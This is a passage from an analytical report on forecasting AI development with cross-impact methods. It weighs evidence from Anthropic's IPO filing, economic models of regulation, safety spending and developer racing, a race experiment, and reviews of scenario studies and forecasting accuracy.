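If synthetic data works well, better models produce better data. The matrix entry for the effect of capability on data, now zero, would then have to be positive, which would create a second reinforcing loop. Privacy and copyright rules would also restrict developers less, because they mainly concern material made by people.

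### From revenue to chips

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed publicly in October 2026 to sell its shares on the stock market. Its prospectus shows the link from capability to compute unusually clearly. The table uses figures from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) and *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

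| Anthropic | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute and related infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Share of compute that served customers, at most | 44% | 27% |

Revenue grew fourteenfold and compute spending 3.8-fold, so a 1 percent rise in revenue went with a rise of about 0.5 percent in compute spending. This probably understates the link, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and bought much of its early-2026 compute when its revenue was a small fraction of what it is now.

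Anthropic's contracts for future capacity are far larger. The Indian Express cites a tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some agreements are conditional. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace. Investors can cover some of the gap. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand, enough for about 15 months of those five contracts. Compute purchases thus depend on the revenue that the company and its investors expect, as well as on what customers have already paid.

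The accounts do not cleanly separate cause from effect. Anthropic reports that demand for its models has exceeded the compute available to serve it, so some of its revenue growth must have come from adding compute. The link between revenue and compute may also be weaker in a downturn, because contracted chips can still arrive if revenue falls short, which the company warns could reduce its margins. The accounts also cover only one, very fast-growing company.

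Still, the link's positive sign is hard to dispute, and the delay matters for any forecast of rapid progress. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 18 months pass between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts. If chips take 12 to 18 months to arrive, money a developer earns during the scenario's 18 months would buy compute for the last few months at most.

### From capability to new rules

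The +2 score for capability's effect on regulation is based on the assumption that powerful AI systems alarm voters and legislators. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) attribute recent AI bills, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047, to a surge of attention and concern. The Californian bill failed, so alarm does not reliably produce a law. Laufer and colleagues also note that large technology companies have sometimes encouraged regulation, which suggests that legislators are not the only ones who respond.

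A forecaster who counts voluntary commitments as regulation would record the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as an increase, while one who counts only binding rules would record no change. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, 2026. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

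Gan calls the accord the industry's latest response in a debate over proposals to slow AI development. This description does not show which event, if any, prompted the accord, and the date alone is not evidence that a particular accident or new capability did.

The cause is clearer in one case of a developer restraining itself. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, a reason given in the company's prospectus. The prospect of greater capability slowed capability without any action by legislators. This effect of capability on itself falls on the matrix's diagonal, which is left blank. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators unconditionally but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

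Public opposition can also affect compute without legislation. Local opponents helped to stop 20 or more data-centre projects in early 2026, which is evidence for a negative effect of AI growth on compute. The accounts support a positive effect in the same cell of the matrix.

Before anyone can respond to a dangerous capability, somebody has to detect it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on one scale and assume that tests detect each level with a certain sensitivity, r. If r is constant, the chance that tests reveal that a system has passed a threshold is

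1 − exp(−r × distance past the threshold).

With r equal to 1, the tests have a 50 percent chance of showing that a system has passed the threshold when it is 0.7 units past it, and a 90 percent chance when it is 2.3 units past. Halving the sensitivity doubles both distances.

Better tests shorten this lag, but faster progress does not change it, because the lag is measured in units of danger rather than time. By contrast, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law falls further behind the faster AI improves. Bova and colleagues argue that competition between developers can worsen the testing lag by preventing testers from building up resources or by discouraging anyone from acting on the results. They do not estimate r for real tests, so the model can be used to explain why a delay arises but not to calculate its length.

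### How a rule affects compute, data and capability

The scores of −1 for regulation's effects on compute and data rest mostly on reasoning about costs and permits. Rules on compute should be enforceable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work showing that chips are easy to detect and count, that monitoring them could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

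But a rule can slow capability without reducing compute. In Gan's model of competing developers, a common rule limits the share of compute that each developer devotes to capability research, while total compute keeps doubling every six months. If the rule is allowed to delay AI progress by at most a year, the best one cuts that share from 50 to 7.7 percent and stretches an 18-month period of development to 30 months. In the matrix, such a rule would score 0 on compute and negative on capability, the opposite of the current scores.

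### When a safety rule lowers safety

Models give conflicting results on the +2 for regulation's effect on safety spending, which seems the most obvious of the eight scores. Laufer and colleagues start from the fact that AI products usually pass through two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a use such as medical screening. In the simplest version of their game, the developer first raises safety from 0 to some level, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each company pays the square of its increase, and the two share revenue equal to the final safety level.

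Suppose they split the revenue equally.

1. Without a rule, each company raises safety by 0.25, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.
2. The government then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just under what the market already provides.
3. The developer now adds nothing. The specialist has to do all the work to be allowed to sell, and its revenue of 0.245 still just covers its cost of 0.240.
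4. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls to 0.49.

The loss can be greater. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it profitable for the developer to stop contributing, so a floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level reduces safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A floor at or above that level cannot reduce safety.

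The example also shows why safety and safety spending need separate factors. Under the 0.49 floor, the product becomes less safe, but the two companies' combined spending rises from 0.125 to 0.240 because it costs more for one company to do all the work. If they instead renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit, the developer receives about 88 percent of the revenue and has to do half the safety work, since the specialist would otherwise refuse to sell. Combined spending then falls slightly, to 0.120.

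A rule that binds both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have agreed on this alone, because once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would have gained by doing less. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies call for regulation.

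Tsoy finds no such backfiring in a model where one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, which bear the cost of any accidents. A minimum standard below the market level changes nothing, and a higher one never lowers investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and does not directly represent competition and bargaining.

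The formulas suggest a more specific reason. In Tsoy's model, firms aim for a fixed level of safety and make up whatever the provider leaves undone, as long as they invest in safety at all. In Laufer and colleagues' model, when no rule binds, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however safe the AI already is, so final safety falls if the developer cuts back. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that deploy AI do more safety work when they receive a less safe system.

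Neither paper uses data from real companies. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and covers errors such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also warns that a very strict rule could make firms stop using the AI system or drive the provider out of the market, in which case regulation would also lower deployed capability.

### Competition between developers

Competition has no row in the five-factor matrix, but it affects how much developers spend on safety. In Tsoy's model, firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents takes customers from its rivals. But competition also reduces profits, which lowers the return on safety. If five firms sell products that are half interchangeable, and accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for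 53 percent more safety data than would maximise joint profit. That is still 24 percent less than it would aim for if the products did not compete.

The incentives change when speed wins customers. In Gan's racing model, three developers choose how much compute to put into capability research. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys the value of all three. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

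N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is the sensitivity of the odds to an early arrival (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (assumed to be one half). The result is 8.3 percent. Under a common rule no developer gains a lead, so a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
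|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario. Gan sets the research share of three racing developers at 50 percent and chooses κ to reproduce it, so the model cannot show that real competition is this strong. The 75 percent is again the AI Futures Project's judgement. How much of the danger comes from the prize for speed depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each developer count all the danger it creates closes 39 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the shares are 69 and 20 percent.

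The model holds safety at 5 percent of compute, so it shows how competition affects speed but not how it affects safety spending. Gan does test how safety spending affects competition. If every developer must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, racing becomes less dangerous, so developers race faster. They raise research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, which by Gan's formula shortens the period from 18 to about 16 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. This would leave no compute for customers, which the developers accept because the model leaves out revenue from services. A real company that depends on that revenue would probably respond less strongly.

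*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people behave in a race. The analysis covered 338 online participants, paired to play rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more in that round whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then ended with a probability of 20 percent after each further round, for an average of nine.

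The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could usually earn from the rounds. But the winner could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner who always chose Unsafe would have a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

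The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results behind the paper's title come from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

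The effect of falling behind is less general than the title suggests. It was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The same estimates imply that a larger lead slightly raised the odds that a player who had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival would choose Unsafe again. The evidence that players copy an unsafe rival is stronger, but it is still a correlation, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier.

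Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment could not test whether competition makes people less careful. Participants also bore only their own risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm others too. The results suggest that one developer's caution may depend on what its rival did last, which the matrix cannot represent with a single factor for the whole industry's safety spending.

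### The price of compute

Compute can also affect safety through its price. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More safety compute raises the odds of avoiding a disaster, with an elasticity of α. Better performance makes safety harder, so that a 1 percent gain in performance lowers those odds by θ percent. If developers use c times as much compute for both purposes, the odds change by a factor of

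c^(α − θ × β).

When α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of safety by 1.19 if θ is 0.5, but by 0.84 if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, a higher price of compute therefore improves safety only if θ exceeds α/β. The introduction words this condition differently, but the paper's derivation and simulations support this version.

Subsidies to one developer can also raise or lower safety. A small subsidy may lower it by intensifying the race. A very large one makes safety almost certain in the model, because the rival can no longer compete and the leader can use its cheap compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety scores follow a power law in compute, but they do not measure θ, which determines the sign of the effect. The matrix sets the effect of compute on safety spending to zero, and this model gives no reason to change that to a plus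 or a minus.

### Does safety work speed up deployment?

The +1 for the effect of safety spending on capability assumes that developers can release safer systems sooner and more widely. The argument is strongest for products that customers would refuse if they were unsafe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles, which need both safety and performance to sell. In Tsoy's model, too, firms pay a provider more for access to a safer AI system. Safety research may also improve capability directly, which Gan notes makes it hard to distinguish from capability research. These are good reasons to expect a positive effect in some markets, but none of the three papers measures whether safety work leads to earlier releases.

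Safety research uses chips that could be used for something else. Gan's model of a single developer starts with 50 percent of compute allocated to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan then considers where more compute for safety should come from.

- If customers give it up, safety can rise to 14.8 percent and their share falls to 35.2 percent. Every new capability arrives on its original date, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.
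- If capability research gives it up, safety can rise to 14.3 percent and research falls to 40.7 percent. Progress slows by up to 1.2 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54.8 percent.

Both changes reduce service to customers by the same amount if compute freed at the end of development cannot serve them. Safety spending therefore either has no effect on the pace of research or delays it slightly, depending on who gives up the compute. But taking more than a fifth of customers' compute would presumably reduce revenue, and therefore future chip purchases, an effect that Gan's model again leaves out.

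If customers fund the extra safety work, the developer can lower the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, for the same loss of service, by doing most of that work early. Early safety work has longer to take effect, and customers lose less while models are still weak.

Gan calculates that capability research becomes the cheaper source once it takes up more than 64 percent of compute, and points out that Anthropic spends at least 73 percent on uses other than serving paying customers. But according to Tom's Hardware, up to 7 percent of the company's compute spending may go to free users, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. That 66 percent includes safety research, so the share for capability research alone could be above or below Gan's 64 percent threshold.

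Actual spending on safety is even harder to establish. Gan's 5 percent is an assumption, and at Anthropic it would have come to about $450 million in the first half of 2026. The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

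In the only case observed here where safety or security concerns changed a schedule, Anthropic postponed a training run. One case is not enough to set a score, and a delay before training might still prevent a longer one later. But nothing in this evidence supports a positive effect as strong as 2.5.

### The links side by side

The table includes links that the five-factor matrix leaves at zero and two influences from outside the matrix. "Depends" marks any link or influence whose sign can change with conditions. The confidence ratings refer only to the sign of each effect; its size is less certain in every row.

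| Link | Sign | Best evidence | Delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute on capability | Positive, with shrinking gains | Scaling experiments | Length of a training run | High |
| Data on capability | Positive, if compute grows too | Scaling experiments | Length of a training run | Fairly high |
| Capability on data | Positive if synthetic data works | Reasoning only | Unknown | Low |
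| Capability on compute | Positive through revenue; local opposition works against it | Anthropic's accounts | 12 to 18 months | High |
| Capability on regulation | Probably positive; weaker for binding rules | Recent bills and the 2026 accord | Testing lag, then time to legislate | Low |
| Regulation on compute | **Depends** on whether the rule limits chips or their use: negative or zero | Reasoning only | Unknown | Low |
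| Regulation on data | Negative | Reasoning only | Unknown | Low |
| Regulation on capability | Negative if it limits research | Gan's racing model | Set by the rule | Moderate |
| Regulation on safety spending | **Depends** on whom the rule binds, how strict it is and how revenue is shared | Models that disagree | Not modelled | Moderate for strict rules on both companies, low otherwise |
| Safety spending on capability | **Depends** on who gives up compute, what customers want and how rivals respond | Models and one postponed training run | Unknown | Low |
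| Price of compute on safety | **Depends** on whether θ exceeds α/β | One model | Not modelled | Low |
| Competition on safety spending | **Depends** on whether safety or speed wins customers | Models and one experiment | Unknown | Low |

No single score can represent the rows marked "Depends", and averaging plus and minus would suggest a weak link when the link may be strong in either direction. A forecaster can instead split the factor. For example, "regulation" could become one row for rules that bind only the companies deploying AI and another for rules that also bind developers, each scored separately. If the condition is an unmeasured number such as θ, splitting does not help, and the forecaster has to calculate the result once with each sign and report both.

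## Cross-impact methods in AI forecasting, and the evidence on accuracy

Forecasters do not know whether cross-impact analysis is more accurate than an ordinary guess. Koessler and Schuett, who encouraged AI companies to use the method, could not find any empirical studies of its accuracy. They argue that it might help in theory because it makes forecasts consistent with one another and makes forecasters consider how events interact. For example, a company could ask experts how likely rival releases, new funding rounds and new competitors are, and how each would change the likelihood of the others.

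Consistency does improve accuracy in one provable way. In the earlier example, an expert gives each of three rival developers a 0.5 chance of having the most capable model in 2030. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The expert's three scores add up to 0.75 whoever leads. The nearest consistent forecast gives each developer one-third, and its total is 0.67 if one of the three leads and 0.33 if an outsider does. For any inconsistent set of probabilities for a list of events, the nearest consistent set has a lower total, whatever happens.

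This is a good reason to test experts' probabilities for coherence, as the first view recommends, but not to multiply scores along chains, because a consistent calculation can still start from a wrong link.

### A cited application without cross-impacts

Koessler and Schuett cite the scenarios in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) as an application of cross-impact analysis to AI. The scenarios were built from a survey and divide the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as timeline, race dynamics and international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. Those for race dynamics are cooperation, isolation, monopolisation and an arms race. The paper gives a total of 47 conditions, although its table of scores lists 46. Choosing one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations.

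The researchers reduced these to four scenarios as follows:

1. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much impact it would have. There were 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact.
2. For each pair of conditions, the researchers averaged the two likelihood ratings and the two impact ratings.
3. They removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120.
4. An algorithm sorted the pairs into four clusters with similar values, and each cluster became the basis of a scenario.

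The survey instructed respondents to rate each condition independently. They therefore did not judge whether an arms race makes weak governance more likely, or the reverse, and the averages in step 2 cannot supply that information. Artificial general intelligence has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53 whether the two conditions reinforce each other or conflict. Nor can 0.53 be the probability that both occur, because that probability cannot exceed 0.51, the likelihood of the less likely condition.

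The ratings are not coherent probabilities. Respondents gave 42 percent to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66 percent to 20–40 years and 43 percent to more than 40 years, a total of 151 percent for outcomes that exclude each other. Under Gordon's test for pairs, the experts would have had to reconsider the last two numbers, because they add up to more than 100 percent.

Kilian and colleagues also calculate correlations between ratings, including one of −0.7 between capability and governance, and suggest that a change in one condition could influence another. A forecaster cannot use this correlation as the score for capability's effect on regulation, because it does not show which one affects the other and may only reflect differences between optimistic and pessimistic respondents.

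The study therefore has no chains of influence to add up. Its text describes "a vicious circle" of economic and geopolitical feedback, but the calculation doesn't include that feedback. Convergence Analysis, which studies AI scenarios, describes the four scenarios as clusters of expert forecasts and considers them no more predictive than those forecasts.

### Later scenarios describe links in words

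Three more recent projects address many of the same questions. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five more for British policymakers. *Brace for Impact* (2024) uses a Delphi panel to forecast the effects of AI and geopolitics up to 2040.

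| Work | How it combines factors | Direction of influence | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | Averages of separate ratings | None | Mentioned in the text |
| Özcan and colleagues | Yes-or-no factors, with combinations removed by judgement | Described for some factors | Narrated |
| Government Office for Science | Positions on six scales, chosen by judgement | Described in the narratives | Narrated |
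| *Brace for Impact* | Probabilities along chains of consequences | One way | Only in the theoretical framework |

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, choosing them to be as causally independent as possible. It left out chip supply and the shortage of training data, which it classed as "upstream" because their main effect is to make automated AI research more or less likely. It also classed public backlash as upstream, because it could stop the growth of training runs or lead to an international treaty. These explanations describe directed links of the kind a cross-impact matrix records, but without scores.

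Nine yes-or-no factors form 512 combinations, which the team narrowed down by judging pairs and triplets of factors. For example, it removed all 128 combinations in which the rivalry between the United States and China escalates without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. That judgement assumes a strong causal link between two factors that the team had chosen for their independence.

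The same project gives yearly figures for the compute used in the largest training run. This compute initially grows 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, depending on the scenario, and the growth then slows at a rate the team chose. In one scenario, a major AI incident in 2028 slows growth further. This resembles the balancing loop in which greater capability leads to regulation that limits compute, but the team chose when the incident happens and how strongly compute responds.

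The UK Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 from two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts compared the outcomes and cut the list to 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties and new narratives. In the scenario with the slowest progress, a market correction in 2028 leads to investment cutbacks that constrain safety research. The five-factor matrix has no such link, because it sets capability's effect on safety spending to zero and so ignores developers' revenue.

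The British scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies. This also omits part of the link from capability to regulation. The office acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads to government intervention.

*Brace for Impact* comes closest to calculating chains of effects. Thirty experts took part in three rounds, and the study then simulated thousands of futures. Its results give a 90 percent chance that AI raises unemployment to between 40 and 50 percent, and a 65 percent chance that the resulting pressure on governments leads to social unrest that might escalate into conflict abroad. If the 65 percent applies only to futures with mass unemployment, the chance of both unemployment and unrest is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 59 percent. It could instead be the chance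 of unrest across all futures.

The study also gives a 100 percent chance that regulation fails to keep up with AI. Under Gordon's odds rule, no other event can change a probability of 100 percent, so a forecaster who entered this figure in a cross-impact matrix would rule out any loop in which alarming AI systems lead to effective rules.

No published study appears to use cross-impact balances, MICMAC or EXIT to trace effects among compute, data, safety spending and regulation. The closest is Mohebbi and Torfi's *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development*, which used MICMAC to identify the main drivers of AI development in Iran and then built scenarios with Scenario Wizard, a program for cross-impact balance analysis. Researchers have also applied MICMAC to AI governance.

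AI foresight mostly relies on methods other than cross-impact analysis. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round Delphi study to identify tensions in European AI governance. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) explored AI futures through role-playing games, in which unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. Players respond to one another's moves, so a game can produce feedback without anyone scoring it, but its results depend on who plays.

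### Tests against what happened

No retrospective test of cross-impact forecasts seems to exist in other fields either. Tests of related methods give some indication of what to expect.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) compared nine attributes of past forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones.

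The first result is weak evidence for cross-impact calculations, because they often start from qualitative judgements even though they produce numbers. The second weakens the case for adding up chains of indirect effects. In the five-factor matrix, feedback matters little at first and more as time passes, so the calculation makes the most difference over the periods where forecasts of any kind tend to be least accurate.

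Delphi has a better record than cross-impact analysis only because researchers have tested its accuracy and have not tested that of cross-impact analysis. Koessler and Schuett report that Delphi usually beats both the average of individual judgements and open group discussion for near-term forecasts. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, which covered the mental health profession in the United States over 30 years. The panel correctly predicted whether a development would occur in 14 of 18 cases. Coin tosses would do that well less than 2 percent of the time. But if most of the developments looked likely from the start, answering "yes" every time might have done as well.

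*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested Delphi, group discussion and *structured analogies*, in which forecasters look at how similar past cases turned out. Structured analogies improved average accuracy by 8.4 percent over unaided judgement for events such as conflicts and epidemics. A cross-impact matrix should have to beat this method too. The outcome of a past law already includes the law's indirect effects, so a forecaster who uses it as an analogy does not have to trace them. For AI, it is hard to find past cases that are similar enough.

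### How well people forecast AI

Every cell in a matrix is a judgement about AI, and the record of such judgements is mixed. Convergence Analysis reviews several results:

- In a large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues, the answers varied widely and also depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues concluded that even the combined answers were not an accurate guide.
- Forecasters in a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress did only slightly better than chance, according to one analysis. A separate analysis of other AI questions was more favourable. Convergence Analysis gives a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions, where answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.
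- The Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI.

These forecasts concern single outcomes, and most date from before the recent rapid progress. Newer work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. The AI Futures Project moved its dates for automated coding several years later in one revision and more than a year earlier in the next. The Government Office for Science published its first scenarios in April 2025 and had rewritten all of them by June 2026, because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much.

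Chains can make such errors worse. Suppose experts have an 80 percent chance of getting the sign of each link right, and their errors are independent. Counting cases in which two wrong signs cancel, a two-step chain has a 68 percent chance of having the right sign, and a three-step chain has a 61 percent chance. A forecaster could reasonably prefer an expert's direct judgement of the overall effect to a three-step chain if that judgement has more than a 61 percent chance of having the right sign, even if the expert judges each link more reliably. Nobody has compared the accuracy of these two approaches for AI.

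### If scenarios are for testing plans

Many scenario writers would object to being judged on accuracy. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios "are not predictions" and declines to estimate their likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations also gives no likelihoods, because it wants policymakers to take each future seriously and consider the decisions that could lead to it. By this reasoning, a department can learn a good deal from a scenario that never happens if preparing for it exposes a weakness in the department's plans.

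This is a sensible use of scenarios, but it needs its own evidence. The European Environment Agency found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios. The limited research it reviewed suggests that they can make decisions more robust, improve organisations' performance and help individuals learn. British departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely, which shows that officials find them helpful but not that their policies improved.

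The scenarios would be successful if teams that used them changed their plans, and if those changes proved useful more often than changes made without scenarios. An office could test this by giving the scenarios to some policy teams earlier than others. Outside reviewers who did not know which teams had the scenarios would then judge how well each team's plans worked during the next few major AI developments.

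The links between factors still matter under this defence, because a plan can only be tested against the futures that survive the selection. If governments start an AI arms race before AI research is automated, the Centre for Future Generations will have removed that future because of a mistaken link. The centre also left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That choice suits a stress test, but it means the share of scenarios containing misuse can't be read as a forecast of misuse.

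Outsiders can check some parts of a scenario set against what actually happens. The British report describes the lowest and highest plausible outcomes in 2030 for each of its six uncertainties. If AI in 2030 falls outside one of those ranges, the scenarios will have failed to prepare departments for it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends pairing scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections", which would allow more such checks.

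### A test that forecasters could run now

The dispute over indirect effects is about what a calculation adds to expert judgement, so a fair test should keep the experts and events the same and change only the calculation. It could work as follows:

1. Organisers choose one trigger event that will either happen or not within six months, such as the adoption of a particular AI law. They also choose about ten outcomes for the following two years, covering compute, data, capability, safety spending and further regulation.
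2. They split a panel of experts at random. Everyone estimates the chance of each outcome if the trigger does not happen, and the average becomes the baseline.
3. One half of the panel scores the direct effects among all the events. The other half gives ordinary conditional forecasts for the outcomes if the trigger happens.
4. Before the trigger date, the organisers publish four forecasts for every outcome: the baseline, one using only the trigger's direct scores, one using its total effects, and the conditional forecast.
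5. If the trigger happens, they compare the Brier scores of all four after six, twelve and twenty-four months.

Each event needs a definition that leaves little room for dispute. For example, *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* defines a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that leads a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. For outcomes that are harder to define, organisers could follow Cercas, who had 14 specialists determine which of the trends forecast for 1998–2008 had occurred.

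Scores have to be converted into probabilities before anyone can compare them with events. A simple rule is to add the scaled effect to the logarithm of the baseline odds. In the five-factor matrix with a scaling factor of 0.2, tighter regulation has a direct effect of 0 on a capability milestone and a scaled total effect of −0.149. If the baseline probability is 50 percent, the forecast stays at 50 percent using only the direct effect and falls to 46 percent using the total effect. The organisers have to publish the scaling factor in advance, or they could choose whichever value fits the results.

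The forecasts should also stay unchanged once the trigger has happened. If a law passes and safety spending then rises, adding the effect of the higher spending would count it twice, because the law's total effect already includes it.

A difference of four percentage points is very hard to detect. The table shows roughly how many independent outcomes the test would need for the better forecast's expected lead to be twice its standard error, assuming the better forecast is exactly right.

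| Worse forecast | Better forecast | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 2,900 |
| 50% | 40% | 380 |
| 50% | 30% | 80 |

Ten outcomes from a single matrix would therefore be too few for the test. Eight matrices whose triggers happened would provide 80 outcomes, but related AI events tend to happen or fail to happen together, so the test would probably need more. Organisers can make a clear result more likely by choosing pairs of events for which the direct and total effects differ greatly, and triggers that are likely to happen. A simulated panel like the one in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* could fill in extra matrices cheaply, as long as the organisers report its results separately from those of human experts.

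Comparing the three dates tests the third view. Chips can take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so if that view is right, the propagated forecasts should have little advantage after six months and a larger one after two years. If they never overtake the direct-only forecasts, the chains add noise. If the conditional forecasts do best throughout, experts allow for indirect effects better than the calculation does. If the baseline does best, the panel's judgements about influence have made its forecasts worse.

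Cross-impact balance analysis needs a different test because it gives no probabilities. In the three-descriptor example, only two of the eight combinations are consistent. Analysts could publish a list of the consistent combinations now and check in two years whether the one that occurred is on it. A combination picked at random would be on the list a quarter of the time, so one success would be weak evidence of accuracy. Ten such matrices would give stronger evidence, because six or more successes would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Analysts should still compare the list with the simple forecast that every descriptor stays in its present state.
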